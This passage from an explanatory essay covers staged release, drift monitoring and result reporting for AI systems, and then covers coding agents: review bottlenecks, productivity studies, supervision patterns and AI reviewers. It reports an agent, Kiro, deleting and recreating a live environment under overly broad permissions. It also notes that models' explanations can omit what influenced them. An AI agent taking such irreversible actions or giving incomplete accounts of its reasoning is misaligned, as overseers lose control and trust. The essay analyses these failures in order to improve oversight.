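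A shadow trial can also reveal technical faults, such as missing data or outputs that arrive too late. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial cannot directly establish whether an AI reduces workload or reporting time. The trial may also miss rare conditions, since three months on a power grid could include no heat wave. Engineers therefore add stress tests. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* requires stress tests with inputs such as scans badly distorted by metal implants before an AI's output may influence care.

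### From a few operators to everyone

The next step is a limited release, in which a few operators see the output and can act on it. In a grid control room, two experienced operators might receive switching proposals on quiet weekdays while their colleagues work as before. Engineers can then measure things they could not measure in the shadow trial, such as how long the operators take to check a proposal and how often they accept bad ones. A comparison group is important because a mild month would make any forecasting tool look good.

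Before the release begins, the organisation should decide what would stop it. Suppose it will tolerate harmful proposals 1 percent of the time, and agrees to stop if 4 or more of the first 100 proposals are harmful. A model at the 1 percent limit would trigger this rule about 2 percent of the time, and a model with a 5 percent rate about 74 percent of the time. A stricter rule would catch more bad models but also stop more good ones. For an error that could black out a city, a single case may be reason enough to stop. Someone on every shift also needs the authority to apply the rule, and the old procedure must still work when they do.

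If the limited release goes well, the organisation can add more operators, busier hours and other sites. A planned evaluation period, such as SMART's 90 days, protects people only if its results can still delay this expansion. Each new site needs its own short shadow trial. Across the four health systems, the score threshold at which version 2 caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold.

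Healthcare organisations have little guidance on testing AI and managing it in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, cites a 2026 finding that no formal guidance exists for silent trials. The review also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### Watching for drift

After release, conditions can change until the earlier tests no longer resemble them. Counting serious errors detects this slowly. If a load model's very bad forecasts increase from 1 evening in 100 to 1 in 20, the control room will see only one or two a month. Tracking the size of every error detects the change faster. Suppose the daily errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 15 megawatts. The average error over 30 days should then stay within about 5.4 megawatts of zero in 95 percent of months.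 If the model begins to forecast 10 megawatts too low, the average for the first month has about a 95 percent chance of falling outside that range.

This works because control room operators learn the true load every evening, whereas airport staff do not learn about objects that both the detector and the patrols miss. Staff can get some of that information by placing test objects on the runway when no aircraft are using it.

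Successful warnings make monitoring harder. If an operator acts on a warning and prevents the overload, the records contain a warning with no overload after it, just as they would for a false alarm. Engineers who retrain the model on those records may teach it to stop warning in the cases where it was most useful. They should record what the operator did and estimate the load the line would have carried if the operator had done nothing.

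### What survives an update

Drift is usually corrected by updating the system, but an update also invalidates some of the evidence for the system. Littlewood and Strigini observed that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. They thought people could become confident in a repair only by running the repaired software for a long time without a failure. Engineers of mechanical systems often build trust through a series of small improvements, but this works only when they understand how each part affects the whole. In some large programs, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

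Retraining a model can change its answers anywhere, so its failure-free record does not automatically pass to the new version. Other evidence lasts longer.

| Evidence | After the runway detector is retrained |
|---|---|
| Records of weather, light and traffic at the airport | Still valid until conditions change |
| Test images with correct answers | Reusable, if nobody used them to train or choose the new version |
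| 30,000 trials without a failure | Valid only where engineers confirm that the new version's answers are also right |
| Measured delay from image to alert | Needs a quick check, especially if the model is larger |
| Controllers' knowledge of its weak points | May now mislead them |
| Tests of the separate runway radar | Still valid |

Engineers comparing the two versions on the same cases need to examine only those where the answers differ. If the old detector was right on all 30,000 test images and the new one gives the same answers, the new one has also passed 30,000 trials. If they differ on 40 images, the new one is wrong on those 40, and the upper bound on its error rate is higher than the old one's. If the engineers then use those 40 images to correct the model, they need fresh images to support the original claim.

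Local training has a similar effect. Each of the four health systems had adjusted version 2 to its own patients, so the study effectively tested four related models. Its results give another hospital good reason to try version 2, but the study did not test the copy that hospital would use.

### Stating results for operators

Operators need the results for each condition because an overall score can hide a serious weakness. For example, a runway detector that finds 3,318 of 3,330 test objects, or 99.6 percent, could still perform poorly in one condition.

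| Condition | Objects shown | Missed | Upper bound on share missed | Advice to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, high sun: luggage and metal parts | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | Rely on it between patrols |
| Dry, high sun: animals | 30 | 0 | 10% | Request a patrol if a pilot reports an animal |
| Dry, low sun: all objects | 300 | 12 | About 6% | Order extra patrols around sunrise and sunset |
| Dark or wet runway | 0 | None | Unknown | Do not rely on it |

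The detector missed no animals, but 30 trials are too few to show that it finds them reliably. A controller could also easily mistake the empty row for good performance, because it lists no weakness.

Results should also include cases where the system gives no answer. Version 2 of the sepsis model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis during that time, and the study left them out. The threshold that caught 60 percent of the remaining cases would therefore have caught only about 42 percent of all cases. A nurse who knows this will watch new arrivals more closely.

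Counts are often easier to use than rates. A Michigan nurse can judge what to expect on a shift from "Of every 100 patients this alert flags, about 13 develop sepsis," but not from an AUC of 0.82. Telling people about a model's limits in advance had only a modest effect in the experiment with skin images, so showing the relevant limit when people are making a decision is probably better. The runway display could show "low sun: may miss about 1 object in 25" whenever the sun is low, and engineers would have to revise that message after each retraining.

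## When AI takes over the engineers' own tasks

The engineers who test a runway detector and write its warnings increasingly use AI to produce the software around it. The AI may write the code and the tests, and comment on the result. The engineers are still responsible for that software, so they become operators of the AI. They have to decide when to rely on its work, as a grid operator does with a load forecast, and the software's users depend on that decision.

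### From writing code to checking it

Software teams usually keep one shared version of their code. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, colleagues review it, and someone merges it into the shared version once the reviewers approve. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands, and try again when a test fails. Atlassian, which sells software to such teams, interviewed engineers who leave most of the coding to agents and now largely write instructions and review the agents' work.

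| Step | Before | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | The engineer notes the goal and settles details while coding | She writes the details down, or leaves them to the agent |
| Delegate | She writes the code and its tests | She gives the agent files and permissions, and approves or watches its actions |
| Review | She reads a colleague's change | She reads the agent's changes, which may be larger and more frequent |
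| Merge | A colleague approves | A colleague approves, or an automatic reviewer does |
| Respond to incidents | She traces the fault through code that someone on the team wrote | She traces it through code that perhaps nobody on the team has read closely |

When engineers review an agent's code instead of writing it themselves, they lose the step that makes them notice questions the request left open. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for an alarm that sounds when a line carries more than 95 percent of its limit for five minutes. The agent's code treats a missing meter reading as zero, which restarts the five-minute clock. If the meter drops one reading every four minutes, the alarm will never sound. An engineer writing the rule by hand would probably have wondered how to handle missing readings, but a reviewer sees tidy code that matches the request and has to think of the question herself.

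Reviewing a colleague's code has the same weakness, but the reviewer can ask the colleague what he considered and may know which parts he tends to rush. An agent will also answer questions about its code, but its answer may leave out what influenced the code, just as the models that Chen and colleagues tested often did not mention the hints that had changed their answers.

In a survey by the software testing company TestMu AI, 81 percent of teams admitted to merging AI-generated code they didn't fully understand, according to TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*. TestMu AI sells a remedy for this problem, and the figure doesn't distinguish teams that did this once from teams that do it every day. Developers also merged human-written code they only half understood, but its author could usually explain it.

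### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

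By the end of the study period, among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average active developer authored 44.3 pull requests per month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company had labelled about 90 percent of the latest pull requests as AI-authored. AI use may not explain the whole increase, because other things at the company changed too. When He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same calendar months, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

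Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company mostly made up the difference with automatic review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
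| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests than before, roughly 65 instead of 39, but the total grew faster.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden rise in faults that engineers noticed and undid. It is much weaker evidence that review still works well, because the revert rate also depends on the quality of the code. Suppose 10 of every 100 pull requests used to contain a serious fault, and reviewers caught five. If AI writes cleaner code, with serious faults in only six, and reviewers catch just one, five still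 get through. The revert rate would stay the same, even though reviewers now catch a sixth of the faults instead of half.

A flat revert rate also means more reverts as the number of pull requests grows. At a hypothetical rate of 1 percent, 1,000 pull requests include 10 reverts and 3,100 include 31. The revert rate excludes faults that nobody has found yet and those that engineers fix with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, but they could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. They found no sign that AI-authored changes led to an unusual number of fixes by the same developer within two weeks.

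Code review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team. A revert rate can't show whether this still happens when at least half of approvals come without a comment. Any loss of this knowledge may become visible only during an incident, when the engineer on call has to repair code she approved but never studied.

Data from other companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* reports that the probability of an incident per merged change more than tripled in the same data. Incidents are closer to harm than reverts are. However, the records come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, and many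 things besides AI changed over the two years compared.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

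The trial does not establish why they were so wrong, but waiting for an AI and correcting its work may feel less tiring than writing code. A developer who feels faster will probably rely on the tool more, whether or not she is.

The slowdown may no longer hold. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
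|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

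When developers withhold tasks from an experiment, the results can miss much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them and saves nothing on the others, for an overall saving of 25 percent. If she withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the experiment includes one task with a saving of 50 minutes and five with none, and the measured saving is about 8 percent.

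For this reason, METR thinks developers probably got more of a speedup from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. In a survey published that May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed. The answers indicate how useful people find AI, but a team that uses them to set deadlines may miss those deadlines.

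### Stated trust and daily use

In October 2026, the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow published a survey of more than 30,000 people. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these answers to a question about how much respondents trust the output of AI at work:

| Answer | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
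| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

About 66 percent of the same respondents used coding assistants or agents, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. Of these, 73 percent used them every day, or roughly half of all respondents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). They mainly used AI to generate code in areas they knew (67 percent) and to look for bugs (61 percent). Only 20 percent used it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers were using.

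Heavy use and limited trust are compatible if developers check the AI's output. The most common answer mainly describes reliance with a check, not trust in Lee and See's sense, and it doesn't show how often developers check. A developer can sincerely give this answer and still approve a long change after a quick look. Some faults are also harder to detect than others. Anyone can see that a button is missing, but the alarm that resets after a lost reading would look correct in every ordinary test.

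The huge increase in trust that Stack Overflow describes, from 31 percent in 2025 to more than 87 percent in 2026, is probably misleading, because the new total includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks and the 2025 survey appears to have asked a different question. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reported that 33 percent of developers in the 2025 survey trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code. A developer who trusts AI only when she can check its work might well have said no in 2025 but been counted as trusting it in 2026. As Our World in Data notes, the respondents are also not a random sample of developers, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

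### Approving each step or watching for trouble

Records of what people do with an agent avoid some of the problems of surveys. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to Blockchain News's summary of the findings.

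One interpretation is that users come to rely too heavily on the agent because it usually works, and approve its requests without checking them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93 percent approval rate for these requests, though that rate alone does not show whether users check them. A more worrying sign is that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew over three months from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is longer than people can usually stay attentive to a display where little happens.

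Anthropic prefers another reading, in which experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions fits this reading, but interruptions would also rise if supervision got worse. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but once she turns the prompts off, she can stop it only by interrupting. The invented cases below each cover 100 turns, ten of which include a harmful action.

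| User | Harmful actions refused at a prompt | Interruptions | Harmful actions interrupted | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, approves each step | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Experienced and watchful | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Experienced and less watchful | 0 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Interruptions rise from 5 to 9 percent in both cases with an experienced user. The less watchful user makes four of her interruptions because she wants to add an instruction or has changed her mind, and she lets through five times as many harmful actions as the new user. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by planting harmful actions in a test environment.

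The comparison has other weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to continue, so they may have differed from other users from the start. They may also give the agent harder work, which would need more interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users changing the default setting to suit themselves as they get to know the product. The company was measuring its own product and has a commercial interest in the more favourable reading. But few organisations have such data, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing results that critics can use.

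The figures are good evidence that experienced users supervise differently, but not that they supervise well. Each reading may be right for some users. Which kind of supervision is safer also depends on the action. A user can interrupt an agent halfway through a clumsy edit and lose nothing, but interrupting it just after it has deleted a customer database is too late. A sensible arrangement is to let the agent edit and test freely on a copy and require approval for anything hard to undo.

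### An outage at Amazon Web Services

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed Amazon employees, that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 of a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. In Gizmodo's retelling, *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously when it met a problem, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". That action was hard to undo. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that two people normally had to sign off on Kiro's changes, but that Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human error.

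Amazon published a rebuttal. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes the company as saying that the event affected only a tool that helps customers track their costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that the cause was a misconfigured role, which gave someone broader permissions than intended. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson called the event "user error" and "not AI". Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

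The two accounts of the December event are compatible. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both an agent that deleted the environment and permissions that allowed it, and a change to either would have prevented it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but an experienced engineer might well have looked for a smaller repair. Neither side is neutral, since the employees were anonymous and Amazon sells the agent.

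For trust, the agent's permissions matter more than the label. Two-person approval made it reasonable to let the agent propose drastic changes, because people would see them first. When the agent received its operator's permissions, that protection disappeared, and the operator was relying on the agent's judgement, perhaps without knowing it. Amazon blamed the user in its statement, but its remedy was to change the system by making peer review mandatory for access to systems in use.

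Three months later, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. According to Fortune (2026), a senior vice president's internal email described new safeguards, including a requirement that more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. This rule helps only if those engineers have time for the extra reviews.

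### Can AI review AI?

Many companies respond by having an AI review the changes, as the one that He and colleagues studied did. The reasoning behind this goes as follows:

1. Agents produce more changes than people can review carefully.
2. An AI reviewer finds many of the faults in a change, quickly and cheaply.
3. Among these are faults that the AI author could not find for itself.
4. The faults that remain do less damage than those that hurried human reviewers would miss.
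5. Therefore AI can take over much of the review.

The first premise fits the evidence from that company. Critics mostly dispute the third premise, because the author and the reviewer may miss the same errors. They may be the same model, or models trained on much of the same public code. Even programs that people write separately tend to share failures.

After an AI has reviewed AI-written changes, a mediocre reviewer with different weaknesses can catch more of the remaining faults than a good one with the same weaknesses. Suppose the changes contain 100 faults and the AI reviewer catches 80 percent of faults in an ordinary sample. If its errors are independent of those made by the model that wrote the changes, 20 faults remain. But if 30 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer catches none of those and 80 percent of the other 70, so 44 remain. A second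 AI reviewer with the same weakness would reduce the 44 only to about 33, while a person who catches just 40 percent of faults of either kind would reduce them to about 26.

Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers do resemble each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two people and 5.1 percent for a person and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct, so the AI reviewers were a useful addition to a human panel. These figures don't show whether AI reviewers miss the same faults, which is the objection, because reviewers can agree by all noticing the obvious ones. Scientific papers also differ from code, which a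 reviewer can run.

TestMu AI's survey found that, among teams that had a second model grade the code, 29 percent shipped code they did not understand, compared with 15 percent of other teams. The grader may not be the cause, because teams with the most AI-written code may be both the most likely to use one and the most likely to lose track of their code. But teams can easily treat a passing grade as a reason not to read the change.

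Defenders of AI review reply that a team can use a model from another company as the reviewer, which should help, although the two companies' models may not fail independently. The team can also give the reviewer different information, such as records of past incidents, and withhold the author model's explanation of its code. It can also add checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement, such as tests that people wrote from the requirements. Tests that the author model wrote from its own code are much weaker, because they may only confirm what the code already does.

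Their most persuasive reply is that human review is worse than critics imply. At the company in He's study, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment even before the volume rose. An AI reviewer that reads every line may well do better than a person who approves changes without reading them. This defends the fourth premise for routine changes, where a missed fault does little harm. It is less convincing where a single fault could disable an alarm or delete a service, because the team can spare the time for a person to read those changes slowly.

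At that company, AI reviewed 84 percent of pull requests by the end, and the revert rate stayed flat. This is weak evidence for AI review, for the same reasons that it is weak evidence about review in general. A team could get better evidence from a direct test, by planting 200 known faults in changes an agent wrote, including mistakes the agent has made before, and counting how many the AI reviewer misses, how many the human reviewers miss, and how many both miss. The team could then write down, as in a small assurance case, which kinds of change may go through without human review and what evidence supports this.

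The overload alarm would be a good case to include. An AI reviewer given only the original request might accept the code as readily as a human reviewer would, because the request does not mention missing readings. A test that randomly deletes meter readings would expose the fault within minutes, but an engineer or a model first has to think of that test. People who have worked with real meters know how often readings go missing, and a team that merges the code without asking them loses that knowledge.
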